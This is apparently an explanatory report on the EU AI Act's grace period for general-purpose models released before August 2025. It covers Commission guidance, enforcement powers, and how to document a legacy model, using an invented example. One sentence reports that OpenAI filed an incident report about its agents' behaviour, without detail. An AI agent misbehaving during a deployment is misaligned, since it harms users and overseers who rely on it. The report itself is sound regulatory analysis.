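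No summary for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 seems to have surfaced. AIAL has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models whose summaries it considers missing, but neither model is on either list. The researchers may regard both as legacy models. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) excludes models with a 2027 deadline from its count of missing summaries. The researchers may also not have assessed the two models yet.

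OpenAI does not say in any of the documents discussed here how it classifies GPT-5. It has published a summary for GPT-5.2 and apparently none for GPT-5, but that does not show that it considers GPT-5 a legacy model. AIAL also could not find a summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, so there can be other reasons for a missing summary. It may be late or hard to find, or the company may believe that another summary already covers the model.

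### Why outsiders cannot check the claim

Product names are a poor guide to how models relate to each other. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that the model does not modify a prior one, and the company says the same of GPT-5.2, although their numbers make both look like updates of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeats the statement for a model with a new main number.

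Claude Opus 4.1 presents the opposite problem. Its name suggests that it is an update of Claude Opus 4, which came out before the cut-off. If Anthropic made it by training Opus 4 further, it shares the grace period. AIAL was right to list its summary as missing only if Anthropic instead pre-trained it from scratch. The name and release date fit both possibilities equally well.

Data collection dates do not help much either. OpenAI states that some of the data for GPT-5.2 dates from as late as August 2025. But a company can add recent data when it trains an old model further, so recent data does not prove that the company did a new pre-training run.

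The reliable evidence of shared pre-training is in the developer's own records, above all the logs of its training runs and the parameters each run started from. The technical documentation should describe the training process, but only authorities can ask for it. The public training-content summary has an entry on model dependencies, which would at least make the company's claim public. But a provider that considers a release part of a legacy model does not have to publish that summary until August 2027, and until then it can rely on shared pre-training without telling the public.

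Even a published summary may not make clear which versions it covers. OpenAI does not list the later releases covered by its GPT-5.2 summary, which might include GPT-5.4, a model OpenAI names as a source of synthetic data for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, AIAL found a summary of the Luna version but none for Sol. The researchers reasoned that OpenAI might not owe a separate summary if Luna was the base for Sol, but they could not find out whether it was. They decided to treat such versions as separate models in future assessments. That rule is workable for a research project, but it is not the Commission's, so AIAL's list of missing summaries may include some that are not legally due.

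When a developer publishes a model's parameters, researchers can compare two versions directly and look for signs of a common origin. They cannot do this with closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, so only the AI Office can test a company's account of their origins.

### Should later versions share the extra time?

The best evidence for the Commission's reading is the Council Presidency's 2024 note from the negotiations, in which the Presidency remarked that substantial modifications make no difference. The note has no legal force, but it shows that the negotiators had considered modified models and did not want modification to end the extra time.

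There is also a practical argument for giving later versions the extra time. The documentation for a 2026 version has to describe its pre-training, which may date from 2023 or 2024. If every update triggered immediate duties, a provider that improved its model would have to reconstruct those old records right away, although the legislators had given it until 2027. It could avoid this only by not updating the model, even when an update would fix faults or make the model safer.

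The European Commission has decided that a provider's own changes never create a new model. The main difficulty with this position is the wording of the Act. Article 111(3) covers models "that have been placed on the market" before the cut-off, and a version that nobody outside the company could use until 2026 does not easily fit that description. The Act's preamble also mentions that companies can modify or fine-tune models "into new models", without distinguishing between the original provider and others. The Commission quotes this passage when it discusses downstream modifiers, but not when it discusses a provider's own changes.

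The Commission also took the idea of a lifecycle from passages in the preamble where the legislators require providers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing risks and maintaining security after release. A broad definition is protective there, because it prevents a provider from arguing that its duties ended at launch. In the transition rule, it delays protection by extending the extra time to versions that did not exist when the rules began.

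This also weakens the case for treating providers and modifiers differently. The Commission argues that a modifier needs separate duties because the original provider cannot foresee how a large change by someone else will affect systemic risk. That makes sense for new models, because the provider must already assess its own changes and the modifier assesses the changes it makes. But the provider of a legacy model does not yet have to assess anything under the Act. It can add 2.0×10^25 FLOP without immediate duties, while another company that adds 1.2×10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

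Simmons & Simmons wanted to remove this difference by extending the grace period to every modified version of a legacy model, whoever made it. Before the Guidelines came out, the firm argued that it would be "farcical" if changing a few parameters triggered duties when none applied to the entire original model. It also feared that small businesses, which often depend on modified models, would bear the cost, and that any line between minor and major changes would be arbitrary and hard for them to apply.

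The one-third test resolves most of this question. A shop that fine-tunes a model for its customer service will fall far below the limit. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, as the firm predicted, but businesses can at least calculate whether they exceed it.

Two of the firm's objections still apply to the few companies that exceed the limit. First, a claimant could sue the modifier while the original provider was still protected. Second, under the Act's preamble, a modifier can comply by adding information about its changes to the existing technical documentation, but a legacy model may have none before August 2027. The modifier would then have to explain its changes to a model whose own design nobody has yet documented for the authorities.

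## What the AI Office expects and can enforce before August 2027

In paragraphs 110 to 115 of the Guidelines, the European Commission explained how it would handle the first years of the new duties. It offered providers of legacy models general support from the AI Office and one specific concession, on retraining. Its enforcement powers began a year after the duties did, and it can probably already use some of them on legacy models.

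### What providers do not have to redo

Retraining and unlearning (altering a finished model so that particular training data no longer influences it) matter here mainly because of copyright. A developer's web crawler may have collected pages in 2022 despite rights holders' notices, and a copyright policy adopted in 2027 cannot change what the model learned from those pages. If the Act required the developer to undo that learning, the developer might have to retrain the model from scratch.

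In paragraph 111, the European Commission tells providers of legacy models that they do not have to retrain or unlearn in three situations:

- "it is not possible to do this for actions performed in the past";
- the provider lacks part of the information on its training data;
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its training-content summary.

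The sentence is unclear. "This" appears to mean retraining or unlearning, but actions can't be retrained. Missing information is a good reason not to unlearn, because the developer has to know what to remove, but it is a strange reason not to retrain. And if the three situations are conditions, a provider that meets none of them would still have to retrain or unlearn.

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft from April, has a clearer version of the first situation, in which "implementation of the measures for copyright compliance is not possible" for past actions. "This" therefore seems to have replaced a phrase about copyright measures, such as making a crawler respect a notice. With that phrase restored, all three situations are reasons why an old model's compliance may be incomplete.

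Paragraph 111 probably means that a provider may explain these gaps instead of rebuilding the model to close them. This fits Article 53, which requires a copyright policy and several documents but does not mention retraining.

The stricter reading is still possible, because both versions introduce the three situations with "where". On that reading, a provider that has complete records and could easily remove a few reserved works from its model would get no relief. The law firm Orrick leans this way in its comparison of the draft and final texts, *EU Commission* (2025), which describes retraining as "not required if not feasible". A cautious provider would therefore explain in its copyright policy why it cannot reasonably retrain or unlearn, even if it thinks the Act would never require it to.

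The relief is limited on either reading. The Commission mentions only the copyright policy and the training-content summary as places to disclose gaps, and it offers no similar relief for the technical documentation or the information for businesses. For example, paragraph 111 does not directly excuse a provider that never recorded how much energy a 2023 training run used.

The relief in paragraph 111 probably does not extend to safety either. If a legacy systemic-risk model turns out to give useful help to people planning cyberattacks, its provider must mitigate that risk from August 2027, and further training may be the only effective way. The provider could not safely rely on paragraph 111 to refuse that training, because the draft's wording and the choice of documents both suggest that the Commission had copyright in mind.

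Nor does the relief protect a provider from copyright claims, because the Guidelines do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability.

The final text is more generous to later versions of a legacy model than the draft was, at least on paper. The draft relief applied to models "already trained before 2 August 2025", but the Commission removed those words. The final text also gives later versions the extra time, so a provider could claim the relief for training it did in 2026. However, it would have trouble justifying missing records from that training, because by then it knew what it would have to document.

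The Commission does not define a disproportionate burden or give examples. The provider's size presumably matters, since a search through old storage could occupy half of a start-up's engineers for a month but be a minor job for Google.

The Commission also dropped the draft's request that providers of legacy systemic-risk models contact the AI Office if they expected difficulties. These companies have the most work to do, but the final Guidelines contain only a general offer of support to all providers of legacy models.

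### The different treatment of newer models

During the year without enforcement, the Commission asked providers of newer models to contact the AI Office immediately if they needed help. It promised particular consideration to companies releasing their first systemic-risk model, so they could bring it to market on time. It also plans to take into account that outside evaluators are still developing their methods. The Guidelines set no end date for that last allowance.

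The European Commission gave companies that had signed the Code of Practice a further assurance in its questions and answers on the Code. Until 2 August 2026, signatories that did not carry out every commitment immediately would count as acting in good faith, and the AI Office would not reproach them for violating the Act.

The Guidelines provide for fines against providers "not fully compliant on that date", which suggests that the Commission will not punish providers who were late but had complied by then. A company that released a model in September 2025 and published its training-content summary the following July would probably not be fined for the ten-month delay, though the Commission has not promised this.

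The relief in paragraph 111 does not apply to newer models, which can produce odd results. Suppose two companies each trained a model in 2024 and lost some of their records, and one released its model in the EU in June 2025 and the other in September. Only the first company can rely on the relief, while the second has to negotiate with the AI Office over the same gap.

### Which enforcement powers reach a legacy model

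Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In its overview of these powers, the Future of Life Institute distinguishes providers' substantive duties, such as documenting a model, from procedural ones, such as answering the Commission's questions and giving it access to a model. Substantive duties can take months of work, which is a sensible reason for a transition period, but providers don't need two years to answer the Commission's questions.

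However, the literal text of Article 111(3) covers both kinds, because it postpones "the obligations laid down in this Regulation". A provider could argue that it does not have to answer the Commission's questions about a legacy model until August 2027. It could add that the general duty to cooperate with the Commission, in Article 53(3), is one of the postponed duties.

The argument is probably wrong, because the specific duties to answer requests and give access are in Chapter IX, and in the Guidelines the Commission presents Article 111(3) as an exception to the duties in Chapter V. Under Article 101, refusing a request is also a ground for a fine, separate from breaching the Act's other provisions. The table assumes that the Commission's powers apply to legacy models and that Article 111(3) postpones the substantive duties in full.

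| Power | Can the Commission use it on a legacy model before 2 August 2027? |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Yes, but the provider may not have the Chapter V documents yet |
| Evaluate compliance (Article 92) | Yes in principle, but there is little to check |
| Evaluate systemic risks (Article 92) | Yes, if it is a systemic-risk model |
| Require the provider to meet its documentation duties (Article 93) | No |
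| Require risk mitigation (Article 93) | Yes, if an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Yes, though this would be hard to justify without a serious risk |
| Fine the provider for missing documents (Article 101) | No |
| Fine the provider for refusing or misleading the Commission (Article 101) | Yes |

Information requests are most useful for checking whether a model is a legacy model. Article 91 lets the Commission ask for the documents a provider has drawn up and for other information it needs to assess compliance. It can ask for the contracts and access logs that show when a model reached the EU, and for the training logs that show whether a later version had its own large pre-training run. It cannot obtain documents that a provider has not drawn up and does not yet have to.

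If a provider answers such questions falsely by presenting a newly pre-trained model as an update of an old one, the Commission can fine it both for the misleading answer and for not having the documents that were due on release.

Evaluations matter most for systemic-risk models, because the Commission can investigate their risks without first suspecting a breach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request the model's weights, source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026.

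The scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt such an evaluation. If a simple majority of its members agree, it can formally alert the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel does not have to allege a breach, so it can issue an alert about a legacy model as easily as about a new one. National authorities can also ask the Commission to act when their own work requires it.

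If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. The Commission can therefore assess a legacy model and order changes even if the provider has no duty yet to assess it. The two sides would probably negotiate first. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an order normally follows a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding.

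The Commission's fastest remedy, urgent interim measures, is much harder to use on a legacy model. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order these measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. But it must first find that the provider has, on the face of it, infringed the Act. Missing risk assessments would not count for a legacy model because they are not yet due, so the Commission would need some other breach, such as a refusal to give evaluators access.

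xAI, for example, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. If people in the EU could use it from that day and its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, then in December 2026 the Commission could ask xAI for proof of the launch date, test the model for systemic risks and require safeguards if the results were alarming. The Commission could fine xAI for refusing to give evaluators access to the model, but not for having no training-content summary for Grok 4.

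Before the Commission can fine a provider for missing the August 2027 deadline, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The delay may not be long, though, because the Commission can investigate before it opens proceedings.

### What the Commission has said and done so far

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the office now expects companies to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or systemic-risk models, drafted the documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

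More than 30 providers received requests, according to Cornelißen. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described two strands, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies when she announced this first use of the powers.

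In the remarks quoted by Cornelißen, Regnier does not distinguish between legacy models and newer ones. A company whose only models date from before the cut-off should still answer a request on time. It can identify each model, give evidence of when the model entered the EU market, and explain that the documents are not due until August 2027. If it ignores the request, it risks a fine, which the grace period probably does not prevent.

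The Commission's public statements about enforcement have been less careful than its legal guidance. Its July announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), states that "all providers" of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary, but does not mention legacy models or August 2027. On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models. Neither statement is accurate for the documents of a legacy model.

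The Commission's guidance supports the later date. Its questions and answers on the Code and on the Guidelines both give 2 August 2027 as the deadline for legacy models, but each does so in a single sentence and doesn't explain what providers must do before then. The page on the Code is marked as updated in July 2026 but still describes the Guidelines as forthcoming, so officials may not have reconsidered that sentence recently. Writing after the Commission's powers had begun, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also gave August 2027 as the general deadline for older models.

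The July 2025 text of the Guidelines appears to be current, as the European Commission's official page for them listed no later version in April 2026. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the Guidelines as it gains experience with enforcement. It could therefore clarify or narrow paragraph 111 before the deadline, so a provider that relies on the relief should check for a new version before finalising its documents.

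Known enforcement work has focused on the latest models and recent incidents. In September 2026, according to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents' behaviour. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. Because its evaluation unit is small, the AI Office has good reason to leave most older models until their deadline.

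Disputes over the grace period could arise before August 2027, because a company that wrongly claims it may already be in breach. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at model providers. An employee who knows that a supposed update had its own large pre-training run could report it there, and the AI Office could then request the training logs.

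## Preparing the documents for an older model

A provider that wants to keep a legacy model on the EU market has just under eight months left to document it. Gathering the information is more work than writing it up. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* covers most of what every provider must give authorities and businesses, and its recommended lengths for written answers add up to only about 3,000 words. But finding out in 2027 where a team got its training data in 2021 could take months.

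The form is part of the Code of Practice. Companies that have not signed the Code can also use it as a work plan, since they will probably have to compare their own measures with it anyway. But the Code's drafters mostly had new models in mind and tied many steps to the date a provider places a model on the market. For a legacy model that date has passed, and the sensible substitute is 2 August 2027.

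### What the company does once, and what it repeats for each model

| Duty | Done for | Already due if the company has released a newer model? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | The company | Yes |
| EU representative (non-EU providers only) | The company | Yes, unless the newer model is exempt as open source |
| Safety and security framework | The company | Only if the newer model has systemic risk |
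| Technical documentation | Each model | No |
| Information for businesses | Each model | No |
| Training-content summary | Each model | No |
| Notification and systemic-risk assessment | Each model | No |

If a company has released new models since August 2025, the grace period mainly lets it delay the items in the last four rows of the table. A company that has released no new models since then can still delay all seven.

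A provider that already has a copyright policy must still work out which measures it can apply to the older model. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, a summary from a network of museum organisations, lists the code's main copyright measures. Signatories respect machine-readable opt-outs when they crawl the web, take steps to stop their models from producing infringing content, and give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

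Of the copyright measures, only output filters and complaint handling can still help rights holders whose pages are already in the training data, because a provider can add both to an old model. The policy should therefore state which measures governed the original crawl and which the provider added later. If the provider relies on the relief from retraining, the policy must also disclose that.

The safety and security framework describes how a company manages systemic risks across its models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires the framework to define risk levels, explain which safeguards each level needs, and name the people responsible. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has released a free template whose headings largely follow the Code. A company that already has a framework needs to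 check that it fits the older model, which may lack safeguards that newer models have.

Before appointing an EU representative, the company should check which of its legal entities is the provider of the older model. In its summary for GPT-5.2, OpenAI names its Irish company as the provider and therefore lists no representative.

### Technical documentation

Annex XI of the EU AI Act sets the minimum content of the technical documentation. The provider must give a general description of the model, covering its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution methods, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, and licence. It must also describe how it designed and trained the model, what data it used, and how much computing power and energy the work took. The required detail depends on the model's size and risk profile.

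The Commission's form turns this into specific fields. Some are easy for an old model and others may be almost impossible.

| Item | What the AI Office can request | What may be hard to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of parameters, to two significant figures | Nothing, if the provider still has the model |
| Data | Sources, selection, cleaning and checks for bias; amount to two significant figures | Who obtained a dataset, on what terms, and which filters produced the final version |
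| Training process | Main steps, design choices and the reasons for them | The reasons, if the engineers have left |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days, to one significant figure | Interrupted and restarted runs |
| Compute | FLOP, to two significant figures, with the method | How fully the chips were in use |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, with the method | Meter readings from a rented data centre |
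| Compute needed to run the model | A benchmark result | Nothing, because the provider can measure it now |

National authorities receive rougher figures for some items, such as only the order of magnitude of the training compute.

A provider can often estimate the compute without the original logs. In an annex to the Guidelines, the European Commission describes two methods and accepts any estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. For many large language models, the compute is roughly

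C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes). The alternative is to calculate it from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed that the chips achieved.

Tern is an invented model that a Canadian company released in the EU in March 2024. It has 200 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An old invoice shows that the company rented 8,000 chips for 70 days, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. If the chips achieved 40% of that speed, the second formula gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The two results are close, and both are above the threshold for systemic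 risk.

The 40% is a guess, but Tern would exceed the threshold at both 30% (1.4 × 10^25) and 50% (2.4 × 10^25). The company should still document the assumption and look for training the invoice does not cover, such as later fine-tuning.

Annex XI also allows providers to derive unknown energy use from the computing resources used. Tern's training took 13.4 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew one kilowatt, the total was about 13,000 megawatt-hours. A provider may enter "N/A" in the form only if it cannot estimate its energy use because a compute or hardware supplier has not given it critical information. It must then disclose what kind of information is missing.

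The reasons for design choices are harder to recover because they can't be calculated. Engineers who explain in 2027 why they chose a dataset in 2022 may give the reason that sounds best in hindsight. Emails, meeting notes and code comments from the time are better evidence. If an explanation relies only on memory, the provider should say so.

Under Annex XI, the provider of a systemic-risk model must also describe how it evaluated the model and with what results, how it tested the model adversarially and adapted it, and how the software components fit together.

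The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. For Tern, that period ends in March 2034, less than seven years after the first version is due.

### Information for businesses that build on the model

The information for businesses overlaps with the technical documentation but is shorter. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, the provider must also explain how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, which software versions are relevant, and how large inputs and outputs can be. It must tell businesses what types of data it used, where the data came from and how it prepared the data. Annex XII does not mention compute, energy or evaluation results.

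Annex XII requires the number of parameters, but the form shows businesses only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. A provider that follows the form can point to the Commission's approval of the Code, but giving the exact number avoids any doubt about whether a range satisfies the annex.

The document for businesses that build on the model is probably the easiest to write for an old model, because most of it describes a product that people still use. Article 53 also requires enough information for these businesses to understand the model's limitations. After three years, a provider should know more about those limitations than it did at release, and customer complaints are a good source of information about them.

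Signatories must publish contact details and normally answer a business's justified request for more information within 14 days. If a company that makes recruitment software asks how well Tern handles Polish CVs, and the provider has never tested this, two weeks may be too short to design a test, run it and write up the results. The provider would do better to ask its main customers in advance what information they will need.

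### The training-content summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into three parts: general information, data sources and data processing. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and all kinds of data, whether or not copyright protects them.

The general part includes the type and amount of data, in broad ranges. For text, the choices are less than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. The provider also gives the languages and the latest date on which it collected data. The second part requires different amounts of detail for different sources:

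- For public datasets, the provider names each "large" one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of content, after filtering. If a model's public text datasets came to six trillion tokens, the provider would have to name any with more than 180 billion.
- For data licensed from rights holders, it only has to confirm that it has such licences and for what types of content.
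- It names other private datasets only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- For its own web crawling, it gives the crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of sites, and a list of the most important domain names.
- It discloses whether it trained on user data and names any general-purpose models on the market that generated synthetic data for it.

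In the third part, the provider explains how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining and how it removed illegal content.

The list of domains may be the hardest item to reconstruct. It has to include the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content the provider took from them. If a crawler collected text from four million domains, the list has 400,000 names. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. To compile the list, the provider needs either the crawler's logs or a copy of the data that still contains the web addresses, which developers may have removed when they turned the text into tokens.

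The old crawler's behaviour may be easier to establish, because the provider can read its code if it kept the earlier versions. Old datasets from other people are a problem if their creators have taken them offline. If a public dataset has no working link, the template allows the provider to describe it in general terms and enter "not known" for its dates. The provider can't enter "not known" for the dates of its own crawling, presumably because the Commission expects companies to know what they did themselves.

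A company that has traced the training data for a newer model can reuse the results for older models trained on the same pages. OpenAI dates the crawling for GPT-5.2 from "approximately 2018" to August 2025, so even a model released in December 2025 required records about seven years old. A company should not just copy the format of a published summary, however, because it may not meet the template's requirements. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists only categories, such as patent repositories and government resources, while the template requires the names themselves.

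A provider with several versions of a legacy model should summarize the original's training data first. If the later versions used additional data, their summaries only have to cover that data and link to the original's summary. The provider must put each summary on its official website and on every public channel where it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on more data that changes the summary, it must publish an update every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

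### How to declare an information gap

The Commission allows gaps in the summary of a legacy model if the provider has made its "best efforts" to find the information and the information is either unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve. The provider must state and justify each gap in the normally optional box for additional comments under the relevant part of the template.

The rule covers only "parts of the information", so a provider must still publish a summary. It also does not cover information that a provider has but wants to keep secret. The Commission already took trade secrets into account when it decided how much detail to require for each source.

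The Commission gives no example of a good justification. The following two are invented, and both concern missing domain names. The first is inadequate:

> Some information about web sources is no longer available because we developed this model several years ago. Retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden.

A reader can't tell from this what is missing, how much of the data it concerns or whether anyone looked for it. The text would fit any old model. It also gives two different excuses, although information that no longer exists cannot be a burden to retrieve. A better version would be:

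> The list covers the pages we crawled from March 2022 to June 2023, which make up about 70% of the crawled text. We deleted the web addresses for earlier pages when we changed storage systems in November 2023. In February 2027 we searched the backups, the crawler's database and the archived project folders and found no copy of them. In a sample of 10,000 earlier documents, about half appeared to come from news sites and a quarter from forums.

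The second justification states what is missing and how much, explains the cause, describes the search and provides the best available substitute. A rights holder who runs a news site can see that its pages may be in the missing part and ask further questions. The date of the deletion also matters, because the same loss in 2026 would be much harder to excuse.

If the records exist but are difficult to use, the provider should say how much work it would take to recover them. The AI Office can assess a claim such as "Two engineers would need nine months to restore the tapes." The provider should also say how much of the data the tapes cover, since that affects whether nine months is disproportionate.

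The provider can learn the AI Office's view before August. The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models its first tool of choice. The provider of a legacy systemic-risk model could use these dialogues in spring to raise a large gap in its documentation, while it still has time to search further.

### What a systemic-risk assessment can still achieve

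In the Code's full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again. Every assessment has to cover four risks: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents. The provider reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report.

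A new model should go through this assessment before release. If people have already used a model for three years, the assessment can no longer inform the decision to release it, and a sceptic might call it a formality. The sceptic might argue that the model would have caused a disaster by now if it could, and that criminals have little reason to use it when stronger models are available.

The argument has some force, but it assumes that the provider would have noticed any harm. The Code's drafters acknowledge that the information behind an incident is often scattered, and that companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they learn of the incident. A company that kept few logs in 2024 can't infer much from the lack of known cases. It can't recreate the missing logs either, so it should start tracking incidents now instead of waiting for August.

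An older model's risks can also grow after release, because developers may connect it to new tools or find better ways to make it perform difficult tasks. Under the Code, evaluators must try to match the methods that realistic attackers would use, which means methods current at the time of the evaluation. An assessment in 2027 could therefore reveal abilities that the original tests missed. The provider can then add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model.

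The company also knows how customers use the model, which safeguards people have bypassed and what outside researchers have found. No developer has this evidence before release. A Model Report has to describe how people have used the model, and for Tern the company can take this from three years of records instead of predicting it.

Old test results are less useful. For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A company that kept only the final scores and has since shut down the testing system cannot supply these samples. It will usually have to run the tests again, which gives results for the versions it still has but not for the model as it was in March 2024. It should not compare the new scores directly with the old ones, since the instructions, tools and safety filters have probably changed.

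The Code offers two shortcuts that may help companies with older models. Under one, a company does not have to apply the security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. By 2027, many models from 2023 and 2024 will probably meet that condition.

The other shortcut lets a company do less, such as skipping outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment, but a model released before the safety chapter was published in July 2025 can be used as the reference without one. The company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The model being compared with it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must not raise materially different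 risks.

This saves work for a company with a family of old models, but two nearly identical models from 2024 could apparently serve as each other's reference, so no outsider would evaluate either of them. A careful company would have at least the most capable model evaluated in full.

### A timetable for one invented model

The following illustrative timetable works back from Monday, 2 August 2027, for Tern. The Canadian company has signed the Code and released a smaller model in 2026, so it already has a copyright policy and an EU representative. It has no safety framework because the smaller model poses no systemic risk.

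| Dates | Work | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 26–30 July 2027 | Nothing planned | Leaves a week for delays |
| 12–23 July | Management approves the documents; the company sends the Model Report to the AI Office and publishes the summary and contact details | Approval may require corrections |
| 28 June–9 July | Staff from outside the project compare the documents and answer a mock request from the AI Office | Errors are still easy to fix |
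| 31 May–25 June | The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, adds safeguards and tests again | The first result may be unacceptable |
| 19 April–28 May | Internal and outside evaluators test the model | The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations; six weeks allows for failed runs |
| 1 March–16 April | The company notifies the Commission, approves the framework, rebuilds the tests and drafts the other documents | Evaluators need secure access before they start |
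| 1–26 February | Public call for outside evaluators; first draft of the framework | The Code gives 20 business days as an example for such a call |
| January | Staff list the surviving records, interview engineers and estimate the compute | Early results show where to search further |
| 7–18 December 2026 | The company stops all deletion of old records, collects proof of the EU launch date and decides whether to keep or retire Tern | Any record lost now may become a gap |

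The schedule depends on the evaluations, because nobody can judge Tern's risks until the tests are finished. Other staff can write the remaining documents at the same time. If the company started in April, it would probably have to give up either the outside evaluators or a second round of tests. A model without systemic risk would not need most of the work from February to June, so a start in early spring might be enough if the records are in good order.

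Signatories have to approve their framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model. Notifying early is otherwise harmless, but the company should have a draft of the framework ready before it notifies.

Tern's provider should not count on extra time for the Model Report. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days in some cases so that paperwork does not hold up a release. That reason does not apply to Tern, which is already on the market.

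### Common failures and how a reviewer would notice them

| Failure | What gives it away | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| The provider copies the summary of a newer model | The latest data is newer than the old model, and no later training explains it | Anyone |
| The documents contradict each other | The summary gives less than ten trillion tokens, the technical documentation 15 trillion | The AI Office |
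| The compute estimate leaves out part of the training | The two formulas give very different results | The AI Office |
| The provider presents a new copyright policy as if it had governed the old crawl | The policy is dated later than the crawl | Anyone, if the provider publishes the policy |
| The same excuse appears under every gap | No justification mentions a particular record or search | Anyone |
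| The provider tests only the newest version | Customers can still use versions that do not appear in the test results | The AI Office |
| The provider reuses old scores without the underlying data | It cannot supply the random samples | The AI Office |
| The summary is missing where people download the model | The download page has no copy or link | Anyone |
| Nobody answers requests from businesses | Two weeks pass without a reply | Customers |

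A confident guess is harder to catch than any of these. If an engineer invents a plausible start date for the crawl and everyone copies it, the documents will be consistent but wrong. The best protection is for staff to record the source of every figure and date as they enter it, whether that is a log, an invoice, a calculation or someone's memory. The AI Office can then ask for the log or invoice, and the provider can see which answers come from memory alone.

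## Models withdrawn before the deadline and open weights still in circulation

A provider can take an old model off the market before 2 August 2027 instead of documenting it. Most of the best-known legacy models will be gone by then. It is unclear whether their providers will ever have to document them, because neither Article 111(3) nor the Guidelines mentions retired models. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to retire because people keep using the copies they have downloaded.

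### Which legacy models will be left in August 2027

Anthropic has formally retired all the Claude models it released before the cut-off, although it has kept Claude Opus 3 available to some users. The last two, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, were retired on 15 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI plans to shut down o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, gives 1 December 2026 as the shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

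The table shows how many of the grace period's 730 days each model was, or will be, available through its developer's API. The release dates for the Claude models come from AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 4 foundation models now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), those for Gemini from Google Cloud, and those for OpenAI from the dates in its version names. None of these sources proves when people in the EU first had access.

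| Model | Release or version date | End on the developer's API | Days available after 2 August 2025 | Supply through cloud platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 317 | Amazon Bedrock sets its own date |
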